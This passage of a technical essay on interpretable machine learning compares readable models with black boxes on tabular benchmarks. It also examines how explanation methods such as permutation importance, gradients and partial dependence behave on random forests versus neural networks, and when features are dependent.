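Rudin's 90% example is also a weaker objection when the bank can query its own model. The bank can run the black box and the imitation on each applicant and see exactly where they disagree. But this checks only the outputs. In the age example, the imitation matched every score and still gave the wrong reason. Rudin's objection therefore still applies to the reasons an imitation gives, even when the error in its predictions can be measured.

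### Readable models that nobody reads

An interpretable model can also be too large to read. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that uses boosting to learn one curve per feature and adds tables for selected pairs of features. An EBM with 30 features and 20 pairs has 30 curves and 20 tables. If each table has 16 rows and 16 columns, the tables alone hold 5,120 numbers. An auditor can look up any of these numbers but is unlikely to check them all. The auditor will probably ask instead for a ranking of the most important features, which is a post hoc explanation.

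*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) limits the number of components in a model in advance. On 40 data sets, 16 of them synthetic, the resulting models came within 1.4 AUC points of tuned boosted trees on average, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components. EBMs were slightly more accurate but had much larger tables. The compact models did worse where the outcome depended on three or more features jointly.

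Rudin would handle size during training, by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best such model is computationally hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

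### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin holds that for tables with meaningful columns, forests, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules. One reason to expect this is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an earlier workshop version of the argument, makes exceptions for image processing, speech and some language tasks. In an image, for example, a single pixel means little, so a model has to construct its own features.

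*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

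The best recent evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 data sets selected from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of data sets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines a second measure, which is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, averaged over data sets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 31 October 2026) includes the leaderboard with 99 entries. The table shows the top entry, which uses default settings, and five others in their tuned and ensembled versions.

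| Method | Type | Elo | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Additive model with pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

The EBM ranks above the random forest and is expected to beat it on about 61% of data sets, though their uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. This benchmark therefore gives little reason to choose a forest over an EBM for accuracy. LightGBM is expected to beat the EBM on about 71% of them. The linear model does much worse, which counts against Rudin's stronger claim about logistic regression.

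Cheng and colleagues also report a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which includes data where the test cases come from later periods or different groups than the training cases. On its 98 classification data sets, tuned linear models score 949 on the benchmark's own scale, almost matching tuned forests at 962. The best foundation model scores 1,405.

Tabular foundation models have changed the comparison most. These networks are trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. They then take the labelled cases of a new data set as input and predict without retraining. In 2025 Erickson and colleagues found that these models dominated on small data sets, while tuned networks had caught up with boosted trees. By October 2026 foundation models held the top ten places, and the leader should beat an EBM on about 98% of data sets.

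That percentage measures how consistent the lead is, not how large. If the best model for some task has an AUC of 0.92, and its error (one minus the AUC) is 20.6% lower than the EBM's, the EBM's AUC is about 0.90. That difference could matter a great deal to a lender with a million applicants but very little to one with 200.

A foundation model need not be a black box. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that estimates the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

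The leaderboard's EBM also differs somewhat from the model a person would read. By default, TabArena averages eight copies of each conventional model, trained on different parts of the data, and the tuned and ensembled entries also combine several configurations. Averaging additive models gives another additive model when the target is a number, but averaging their predicted probabilities generally doesn't.

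The leaderboard contains no single trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes them but compares interpretable methods only with one another. On 137 data sets with a numerical target, EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) did best, and single trees did clearly worse. On 79 classification data sets, EBMs had a slight advantage, and the results of most other methods, including optimal sparse trees, overlapped heavily. So the choice among interpretable models seems to matter more for numerical targets.

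An interpretable model's loss of accuracy can also be concentrated in certain cases, which an average doesn't show. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests interpretable rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, on 21,574 cases. The rules did essentially as well as XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on kidneys they certified in two ways. Most of the extra error came from kidneys with only one certification, and the system left unresolved cases to XGBoost. A hospital could use such a design to get readable decisions in the clearer cases without applying a simple rule to the rest.

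Rudin also replies that benchmarks hold the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved accuracy significantly. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse. This is one project, described by a participant, but leaderboards do not measure this kind of improvement.

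### Explaining a model that people can already read

Leblanc argues against choosing between the two approaches, because each repairs weaknesses in the other. Even a fully readable model leaves questions open. The four small data sets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly the same regression line, although their graphs look completely different, so someone who sees only the line cannot tell which data set produced it. Similarly, someone who reads model A cannot tell that savings would have predicted repayment equally well. Explanation methods can show which training cases had the most influence, how much each feature matters, or what change would reverse a decision.

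People can check an explanation against a readable model. If a method lists savings as a factor in model A's decision, the loan officer can see that this is false. Leblanc also cites evidence that methods for measuring feature importance disagree less when there are fewer features, and expects explanations of simpler models to need less approximation.

Leblanc makes this argument in a position paper and calls for experiments to test the benefits. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't justify explaining a black box, because the repairs work only when the underlying model is interpretable. Leblanc disagrees with Rudin mainly about whether to discard explanation methods, and Rudin already grants in a footnote to the workshop paper that summaries of interpretable models are sometimes useful.

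### Where the argument holds

Rudin's argument is convincing for loan refusals, parole decisions and similar cases, where the features are meaningful and a person needs the true reason for a decision about them. The argument also requires that an interpretable model lose little accuracy, which someone has to measure for each task. A lender who now uses a random forest will often find that an EBM does as well. A lender who replaces a foundation model with an interpretable one may refuse more people who would have repaid, so applicants have a stake in accuracy too. Rudin's milder policy proposal suits this situation because it would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

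For images, speech and much of language, it is doubtful that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes, but the objection that explanations can give false reasons for a model's output still applies. A hospital may have good grounds to use a neural network to analyze scans while refusing to treat a heat map as the reason for a diagnosis.

A wrong explanation does less harm when the goal is to find faults in a model. Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition, and concedes that "even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. An engineer who suspects such a fault can cover the word and see whether the prediction changes, so a wrong explanation leads only to one wasted test.

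Regulators and journalists usually can't choose the model they are investigating, so advice to build an interpretable one doesn't help them. Rudin suggests that they call their approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. ProPublica could then use its linear model to describe how COMPAS scores varied with race without implying that COMPAS used race.

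## What a method needs from a model, and when it can transfer

An explanation method can run only on models that provide what it needs. A journalist investigating a secret scoring tool may only be able to submit test cases, while an engineer who has trained a random forest can inspect every tree, so they need different methods. Even if a method runs on a new kind of model, the number it produces can mean something different there.

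### Three tests of transfer

For a method devised for random forests, asking whether it transfers to neural networks involves three questions:

1. Does it run on the new model?
2. Does it still measure the same quantity?
3. Are its cost and reliability comparable?

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after shuffling one feature's values. It can be computed for both random forests and neural networks, but it may not measure the same quantity in each. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three versions in four popular software packages. The first shuffles the feature in a separate test set and measures the whole forest's error. The second uses each tree's out-of-bag cases and averages the trees' separate errors. The third also shuffles the feature among each tree's out-of-bag cases, but averages the trees' predictions before computing the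 error.

Suppose repayment depends only on whether a borrower has a high income, which half of them do, and that a network and every tree in a forest predict repayment perfectly. Shuffling income in a test set gives half the borrowers the wrong value, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. In the version that averages predictions first, each borrower has the right income in about half the trees, so the forest predicts about 0.5 for everyone and the error rises only to 0.25. An analyst who used this version on the forest and the test-set version on the network would conclude that the network relies on income twice as much, even though both models compute the same function.

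Bénard and colleagues prove that, in large samples and under certain assumptions, this factor of two holds whenever the features are independent. When features depend on one another, the versions can also rank the features differently. The analyst can avoid the problem by using the test-set version on both models. The analyst can also reproduce the forest's 0.25 on a network by shuffling the feature many times and averaging the network's predictions before computing the error.

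### Kinds of access

Explanation methods use five main kinds of access:

- predictions on inputs that the analyst chooses;
- the training data, and sometimes the ability to retrain the model;
- splits, paths and leaves;
- out-of-bag cases;
- gradients and activations, which are the outputs of the units inside a network.

Only tree models have splits, but an ensemble of neural networks can also have out-of-bag cases if each network is trained on its own bootstrap sample. Retraining works with almost any learner, but measuring how much accuracy a model loses without each of 50 features requires training 50 more models.

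The table shows what the main forest methods need.

| Method | What it reports | What it needs | On a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling a feature | Predictions on chosen inputs and true outcomes; some versions use out-of-bag cases | Runs with a test set |
| Partial dependence | Average prediction at each value of a feature | Predictions on chosen inputs | Runs unchanged |
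| Impurity importance | Improvement credited to a feature's splits | Splits and the training cases that reach them | Does not run |
| Minimal depth | How near the top of the trees a feature first appears | Splits | Does not run |
| Exact tree Shapley values | Each feature's share of one prediction | Splits, leaves and the share of training cases in each branch | Needs a different algorithm |
| Path rules | If-then rules taken from the trees | Paths and leaves | Does not run, though a surrogate can supply rules |
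| Proximities | Share of trees in which two cases end in the same leaf | The leaf that each case reaches | Does not run |

All seven methods can run on boosted trees, though permutation importance needs a test set, but the results of some mean something different there. Minimal depth distinguishes features less finely when every tree has only three levels. Proximities count all trees equally, which makes sense in a forest. In a boosted model, later trees only correct the errors left by earlier ones, so two cases that share a leaf in a late tree may have little in common.

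Shapley values can be applied to any model, but the fast algorithm for computing them on tree ensembles can't, because it relies on the structure of the trees. The algorithm, described in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), reduces the computation time from exponential to an amount that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that model-agnostic alternatives have to run the model many times for each explanation.

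### Why gradient methods fail on forests

Many explanation methods for networks start from the gradient of the output with respect to the features, meaning how fast the prediction changes as each feature changes. This does not work for forests because a tree ensemble, whether bagged or boosted, computes a function that is constant on rectangular regions of the feature space (*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, 2023). The gradient is zero inside each region and doesn't exist at boundaries where the output jumps.

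For example, suppose a forest of 100 trees predicts repayment from savings alone. Each tree outputs 1 above a single cut-off and 0 below it, and the cut-offs are $40 apart, from $1,020 to $4,980. The forest's output therefore rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A network with two units can compute a straight ramp from 0 at $1,000 to 1 at $5,000. The two outputs never differ by more than 0.005, but the network's gradient is 0.00025 per dollar along the ramp, while the forest's is zero for almost every borrower. Adding trees would make the steps smaller, but the gradient between them would still be zero. An analyst who used the gradient to measure importance would conclude that savings affect the network's predictions but not the forest's.

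Averaging gradients does not make them work for a forest. Integrated gradients, a method designed for networks, averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs and multiplies the result by the change in each feature. When savings rise from $1,000 to $5,000, it gives 4,000 × 0.00025 = 1 for the network, which is the whole change in the output. The forest's output changes by the same amount, but the method would give 0. Extending it to trees required a new algorithm, which Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*. They were working on loan decisions, where lenders may combine boosted trees and a network into one score.

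Other methods replace the forest with a smoother approximation. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) presents FOCUS, which looks for the smallest change to a case that would reverse a tree model's decision. It searches by following the gradients of a differentiable approximation of the trees. This is fairly safe because anyone can run the original forest on the result to check that the decision changes. *TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) adapts a method, first designed for deep networks, that traces a prediction back to individual training cases. According to Haddouchi and Berrado, it uses the structure of the trees to measure how similar two cases are, then builds a surrogate on that measure. Its explanations therefore depend on how well the surrogate matches the forest.

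A simpler remedy is to take finite steps. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) recommends reporting how much the prediction changes when a feature increases by a chosen amount. On both the ramp and the staircase, $400 more in savings raises the output by 0.10. The method needs only predictions and measures the same quantity on both models.

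But the size of the step matters. Adding $10 raises the network's output by 0.0025, while it raises the forest's by 0.01 for about a quarter of borrowers and doesn't change it for the rest. Large steps can take a case outside the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a forest to predict the square of a number between −5 and 5, and steps of 1 from any point above 4 gave irregular effects that they advise against interpreting.

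A zero gradient shows only that no split in the forest passes exactly through the case. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is uninformative, in a precise sense, for trees three levels deep. Suppose a user knows what class of model made a prediction and lists every model in the class that would have made the same one. An explanation is informative if it narrows the list enough to rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases. A zero gradient never does this, because any tree with a split through the case has a near-copy, with the split moved slightly aside, that makes the same predictions on the sample.

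Being able to compute a neural network's gradient does not guarantee that a user can learn from it. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because a function can have any slope at one point and behave differently a short distance away. Gradients become informative if they are bounded and cannot change too quickly. These results concern what a user can conclude without knowing anything more about the model, so they don't imply that a particular network's gradients are misleading.

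### How many forest methods are model-agnostic

Most methods in the forest literature use the trees. Haddouchi and Berrado surveyed 59 papers. They searched five databases and well-cited preprints for work that combined "random forest" with words beginning "interpret" or "explain". The search returned 974 results, 751 without duplicates, and they examined the text of 73. They kept 43 that proposed an original method for general use and found the other 16 by following citations.

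About 97% of these methods are post hoc. The rest provide variable importance, partial dependence and proximities, which forest software produces as by-products. Since permutation importance and partial dependence also require a trained forest, nearly all of the methods could be called post hoc. Only seven or eight of the post hoc methods (13%) are model-agnostic.

Of the 59, almost 40% extract rules, about 30% describe the role of features, 14% are templates or web interfaces for existing methods, and 7% use similarity between cases. The rest, less than 10%, reduce the number of trees or combine several approaches.

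The 13% probably greatly underestimates the share of methods for explaining forests that are model-agnostic. As Haddouchi and Berrado acknowledge, someone who invents a method for any classifier has little reason to put "random forest" in the title, abstract or keywords. If only one agnostic paper in ten did so, the eight in the survey would represent 80, more than the 50 or so that are specific to trees. Their search would therefore have produced a small agnostic share by itself, though Haddouchi and Berrado may be right that the share also reflects how much there is to discover in a forest's structure.

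*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) classifies methods by what they do instead of how their inventors describe them. It calls a method generalizable if it only queries the black box, which makes the method model-agnostic in practice. A method that relies on distances between a forest's trees is therefore not generalizable. Trepan, a 1996 method that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network, was presented as a way to explain networks, but it would work equally well on a forest because it only queries the model.

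In their survey, all four methods that summarise a neural network as a single tree are generalizable, compared with only two of the seven that do the same for tree ensembles. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that in this area methods for networks transfer to forests more easily than the reverse. Researchers working on networks queried the model because its weights offer little help in building a tree, while those working on forests built on the trees they already had.

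A generalizable method is guaranteed only to run on other kinds of model. Whether a method is generalizable depends on the version used. Permutation importance is generalizable when computed on a test set, but not when computed on out-of-bag cases.

### One explainer on a network and a forest

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, tested the same explainer on neural networks and random forests. For each prediction, BELLA finds a large group of similar cases and fits a linear equation with few features to the model's predictions for that group. Radulovic and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 500 units and a forest of 100 trees on 12 data sets with numerical targets, and compared BELLA with several other methods, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the black box's predictions for randomly altered versions of a case.

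| Average over the data sets | BELLA, network | BELLA, forest | LIME, network | LIME, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error in matching predictions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Share of training cases an explanation covers | 49.5% | 64.4% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Similarity of explanations for the five nearest cases (1 = identical) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Radulovic and colleagues conclude that the results for the two models do not differ much. This is fair for most of the averages, but the results differ considerably on some data sets. On house prices, for example, BELLA's error was 2.0 for the network and 5.0 for the forest. Running times were also similar. On the data set with the most features (81), BELLA took an average of 242 seconds for the network and 244 for the forest.

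This is reasonable evidence that BELLA is about as reliable on one model as on the other and takes about as much computation. It also shows that a forest's jumps need not be a problem for a method that works on a large enough scale, because a line fitted to the staircase over several thousand dollars has almost the same slope as the ramp.

The results are much weaker evidence that the network and the forest use the features in similar ways. BELLA never queries the model. It needs only a table of cases with a number for each, and would work equally well on actual house prices. If a network and a forest are both accurate, their predictions are close to the true outcomes and therefore to each other, so BELLA receives nearly the same table for both. Radulovic and colleagues recognise that nobody can be sure the features in an explanation contributed to a prediction. When they tested BELLA on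 linear regressions, whose workings are known, it recovered on average 85% of the five most important features, but nobody has a similar known answer to check against for the network or the forest.

In the twin-feature example, which is the extreme case, models A, B and C agree on every borrower on record. Because BELLA is deterministic, it would give all three the same explanation, even though they use the features differently. Someone allowed to query the models could tell them apart with a single well-chosen applicant.

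## Feature importance and dependent features

Models A, B and C differ only on applicants whose income and savings disagree. Permutation importance creates such applicants because it shuffles one feature and leaves the other unchanged. It began as a method for random forests and is now a common measure of how much any model relies on a feature. It is fairly easy to interpret when the features are independent. When they are dependent, as income and savings usually are, an analyst must decide what "important" means before choosing a method.

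### Shuffling in a forest

Breiman measured importance on the out-of-bag cases, so the procedure needs neither a test set nor a second forest:

1. Grow a tree on its bootstrap sample.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases that the sample left out, run those cases down the tree, and record its votes.
3. Do the same for every other feature, and then for every other tree.
4. For each feature, count the recorded votes on each case and compute how often the majority is wrong.
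5. Report the percentage by which this error exceeds the forest's ordinary out-of-bag error.

If the ordinary error is 10% and shuffling income raises it to 15%, income has an importance of 50%.

Breiman trained a random forest to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the members' votes on one issue tripled the error. A new forest that used only the votes on that issue had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

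In a diabetes data set, feature 2 had the highest importance, followed by features 8 and 6. A forest using feature 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding feature 8 lowered this only to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. If two features are identical, a forest uses both, so shuffling either one raises the error, but neither adds anything once the other is in the model.

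### Model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend permutation importance to any model. Take two independent cases, a and b. Give case b the value of x1 from case a, but keep b's outcome y and its other features, written together as x2. The model's expected loss on such mixed cases is

e_switch(f) = E[L(f, (y_b, x1_a, x2_b))].

Its expected loss on unaltered cases is e_orig(f), and its reliance on x1 is the ratio

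MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f).

A value of 2 means scrambling x1 doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means the model does not rely on x1. Values below 1 can occur if, for example, a model's predictions rise with a feature that lowers the outcome. Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference e_switch(f) − e_orig(f) in place of the ratio. The twin-feature example requires the difference because its models have zero error, so the ratio would divide by zero.

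The most thorough estimate of e_switch uses every ordered pair of different cases, which for 1,000 cases means 999,000 predictions. Another estimate splits the cases into two halves and exchanges their values of x1. This takes only 1,000 predictions, about as many as Breiman's single random shuffle.

Fisher and colleagues alter the inputs to the whole model instead of to each tree, so a test set can replace the out-of-bag cases. They also prove an error bound that justifies using the training cases if the class of models is not too flexible for the amount of data. A large network may well be too flexible, so a test set is safer.

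In the twin-feature example, shuffling x1 gives half the borrowers the wrong income. Model A then predicts 1 instead of 0 or 0 instead of 1 for that half, so its mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. Shuffling x2 does not change its error. The results are reversed for Model B. Model C averages the wrong income with the right savings, so it is off by 0.5 for half the borrowers, and its error rises by 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. Measured as the increase in error, the importances of (x1, x2) are therefore (0.5, 0) for A, (0, 0.5) for B and (0.125, 0.125) for C.

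C's importances add up to only a quarter, although C predicts as well as the other two models. When one feature is wrong, C can still use the other. If the analyst shuffles both columns together, so that each borrower receives another borrower's income and savings as a pair, the error rises by 0.5 for all three models.

For a linear unit with weights w1 and w2, the importance of x1 is 0.5 × w1². In the unit that finished training with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, x1 has an importance of 0.32 and x2 has an importance of 0.02, so x1 appears 16 times as important as x2 purely because of where training started.

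Importance values also depend on the software used. For a large forest that approximates C, the test-set version gives each feature an importance of 0.125. Averaging the trees' separate out-of-bag errors gives 0.25, because half the trees rely entirely on the shuffled feature and the rest don't use it. Combining the trees' out-of-bag predictions before computing the error gives 0.0625.

### Impurity importance

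Forest software usually offers a second measure, impurity importance, which requires no shuffling. Each split in a tree reduces impurity, and the measure credits that reduction to the feature used in the split, weighted by the share of training cases that reach the split. It then adds up each feature's credits and averages them over the trees. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that the definition works with any measure of impurity, including Gini impurity for categories and variance for numbers.

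In the earlier example of ten borrowers, a split on savings reduced the Gini impurity from 0.48 to 0.16, so savings receive a credit of 0.32. Suppose a further split on debts isolates the one borrower with low savings who repaid. This removes the impurity of 0.32 in the low-savings group, but only half the borrowers reach the split, so debts receive a credit of 0.16. The two credits add up to the original impurity of 0.48.

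On the twin-feature data, a single tree assigns an impurity importance of 0.5 to whichever twin it uses and zero to the other. A forest assigns about 0.25 to each. Impurity importance therefore splits a fixed total between the twins, whereas permutation importance gives them a lower total when the model uses both.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) note in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that impurity importance can favor features with many possible split points. For example, suppose the training algorithm uses a feature that is pure noise to try to separate the one borrower who repaid from the other four with low savings. If the feature is an account number, a single cut-off separates them whenever the borrower who repaid has the highest or lowest number, which happens 40% of the time. If the feature is a coin flip, it separates them only when the other four all have the opposite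 result, which happens about 6% of the time.

A forest's deep trees contain many groups this small, so a meaningless feature with many values can get a high impurity importance. Shuffling account numbers in a test set would give them an importance of about zero, since splits on noise don't help predict new cases. Hooker and colleagues cite several proposed corrections for impurity importance.

A neural network has no direct counterpart to this measure. Each split in a tree uses one feature, so the credit for the split clearly belongs to that feature. A unit in a network's first layer usually combines all the features, and units in later layers combine the outputs of earlier units.

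Recent generalizations do not remove this obstacle. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) proves that, for a tree that predicts a numerical outcome, dividing a feature's impurity importance by the variance of the outcome gives an R², the share of the variance explained by predictions that use only that feature's splits. In the lender's tree, the savings split predicts 1 for high savings and 0.2 for low savings. These predictions explain two-thirds of the variance in repayment, which matches the share of credit that savings received (0.32 out of 0.48).

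This result shows that impurity importance is a kind of regression. A method called MDI+ extends that regression, and *Local MDI+* (2025) adapts MDI+ to single cases. But the inputs to the regression are still a tree's splits, grouped by feature. To use MDI+ on a network, an analyst would first have to train a forest to imitate the network, and the importance scores would describe the forest rather than the network.

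### Partial dependence

Importance scores show how much a feature matters but not whether raising it raises or lowers the prediction. Partial dependence shows the direction. The analyst sets one feature to the same value v for every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(case i with the feature set to v).

Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve. Plotting each case separately instead of averaging gives individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves.

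Model A's partial dependence curve for x1 runs from 0 to 1. B's is flat at 0.5, because B ignores income and half the borrowers have high savings. C's runs from 0.25 to 0.75. C's ICE curves run from 0 to 0.5 for borrowers with low savings and from 0.5 to 1 for those with high savings.

ICE curves can show effects that the average hides. Suppose a model predicts 1 when two independent yes-or-no features agree and 0 when they differ. Changing the first feature from no to yes then raises the prediction for half the cases and lowers it for the rest. The partial dependence curve is flat, which could suggest that the feature has no effect, but the ICE curves cross.

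### Cases that never occur

Shuffling and partial dependence both change one feature without changing the others. In the twin-feature example, this gives half the borrowers a high income with low savings or the reverse. The models make no errors on the other half, so their importance scores depend entirely on predictions for people the lender has never seen. C's curves have the same problem, since each ICE curve joins one real kind of borrower to one that never occurs. Hooker and colleagues give the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

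Shuffling income without savings causes two problems. First, it treats income as something that can change while savings stay the same. This may be unrealistic, and knowing the true relationship between the features and the outcome would not fix it. Second, a trained model may predict poorly for combinations of features that are missing from its training data. Hooker and colleagues concentrate on the second problem because it can mislead even someone who accepts shuffling as the right definition of importance.

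Hooker and colleagues simulated ten features, each between 0 and 1, and computed the outcome as a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had no effect, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The first two features had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the rest were independent. In each simulation, they drew 2,000 cases, trained a random forest, a linear model and a neural network with one layer of 20 units, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They then averaged the ranks over the simulations.

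With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the order of their true weights. When the correlation was 0.9, the forests and networks ranked the first two features above the other features with a weight of 1, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked them correctly. For a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance depends only on a feature's variance and estimated weight, so correlation doesn't distort it. The distortion arises when features are correlated and the model is flexible.

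More data reduced the inflated ranks but did not always correct them. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues lowered the first two weights to 0.8, which should have given these features an average rank of 4 (where 10 is the most important). They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. With weak correlations, the inflation disappeared in larger samples. With strong correlations, the average rank fell as the sample grew, but never below 5.

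### How forests and networks extrapolate

To see what goes wrong, Hooker and colleagues simplified the problem to two features with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affects the outcome. They trained 100 forests and 100 networks, each on 200 cases, and found that the two kinds of model failed in different ways.

Suppose the true outcome equals the first feature, and the analyst wants a prediction for a case where that feature is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. Very few training cases are nearby. Some trees reach this point through splits on the first feature and average the outcomes of training cases where they are high, while others split on the second feature and average low outcomes. The forest's prediction falls in between, so it depends on a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Every forest trained on similar data will tend to make the same error.

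The networks showed no such consistent pattern. Their predictions varied much more from one network to the next in regions without training data than in regions with it, and this variation alone can make a feature look important. Retraining a network several times should therefore expose the problem, because the importance scores will change. Retraining a forest may not expose it, because the scores can be quite stable and still be wrong.

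The direction of the error in forests also depends on how the features are related. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that tree-based methods understate the importance of correlated features when the correlations and the effects have opposite signs. For example, wages and pensions might both make repayment more likely, but people with more of one tend to have less of the other. Total income then varies little, so a split on either feature isn't very useful.

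Restricting ICE curves to realistic values avoids extrapolation. Hooker and colleagues do this by drawing the realistic part of each curve as a solid line, but they warn against averaging only those parts. In the twin-feature data, a low income is realistic only with low savings, and a high income only with high savings. The restricted average for income (x1) would therefore run from 0 to 1 even under model B, which ignores it.

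### Shuffling among similar cases

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases that match on the other features, so that borrowers exchange incomes only with people who have the same savings. Fisher and colleagues call the result conditional model reliance, which measures how much a model relies on information that only the shuffled feature supplies. In their example, a model predicts promotions from age and wealth, and conditional reliance on wealth would measure how much the model uses wealth beyond what age already indicates.

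In the twin-feature data, borrowers with the same savings have the same income, so exchanging incomes among them changes nothing. Conditional importance is therefore 0 for both features under all three models, including model A, which uses only income.

Exact matches are rare when the features are continuous or numerous. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. Suppose a regression predicts savings of $6,000 for one borrower and $10,000 for another, but they actually have $6,500 and $9,200. Their residuals are +$500 and −$800. Swapping the residuals gives them savings of $5,200 and $10,500, which are plausible amounts for people with their incomes.

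This method assumes that the residuals are independent of the other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that the assumption holds for features with a joint normal distribution but is restrictive in general. Savings probably vary more among people with high incomes, so swapping residuals between rich and poor borrowers could still create unrealistic cases, such as negative savings.

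Conditional feature importance requires at least one more model for each feature, to predict it from the others. If that model is poor, the replacement values it generates will be too. But *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proves that the method can recognize a feature that adds nothing if either the model of the outcome or the model of the feature is accurate. Bad replacements do no harm if the outcome model correctly ignores the feature. If the replacements are realistic, they are statistically indistinguishable from the original values of a useless feature, so the expected loss stays the same regardless of the outcome model.

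Another approach is to group similar cases into bins and shuffle within each bin. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that with many features the bins have to be large to contain enough cases, so shuffling within them may still require substantial extrapolation.

In the simulations in *TRIP* (2025), ordinary shuffling gave two perfectly dependent features much higher scores than conditional shuffling did. The paper treats the difference as inflation caused by extrapolation and proposes a statistical test for it. The conditional scores were also above zero. If each feature determines the other, exact conditional shuffling could not change either one, so those scores must partly reflect imperfect matching.

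### Dropping a feature and retraining

Another option is to remove the feature, train a new model without it, and compare the two models on a test set. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the standard definition:

importance = average loss of the model trained without the feature − average loss of the full model.

Neither model has to extrapolate. In the twin-feature example, each feature again has importance 0 because the learner can use the other one.

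This procedure measures what Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance, as opposed to model reliance, because it compares two models that share only the algorithm that trained them. It is the right measure for a lender deciding whether to keep paying for data about savings, but it does not show whether the lender's current model uses savings.

Training a new model for every feature may be easy with a small forest but impractical with a large network. Tabular foundation models are an exception, because an analyst can leave out a column and run the same model again without retraining it.

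Hooker and colleagues compared four remedies in their simulation with ten features:

- conditional shuffling;
- dropping the feature and retraining;
- shuffling the feature and retraining;
- replacing the feature with realistic values and retraining.

All four gave the same ranking, apart from random variation, for forests, networks and linear models. As the correlation between the first two features increased, their importance fell instead of rising.

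Shuffling and retraining can give scores of different sizes, because shuffling adds noise while retraining lets the model adapt. In the earlier example where repayment depends only on income, shuffling income in a test set raised the squared error by 0.5. A model retrained without income predicts 0.5 for everyone, which raises the error by 0.25. Hooker and colleagues prove that, in linear models, conditional shuffling also gives about twice the score of dropping the feature and retraining.

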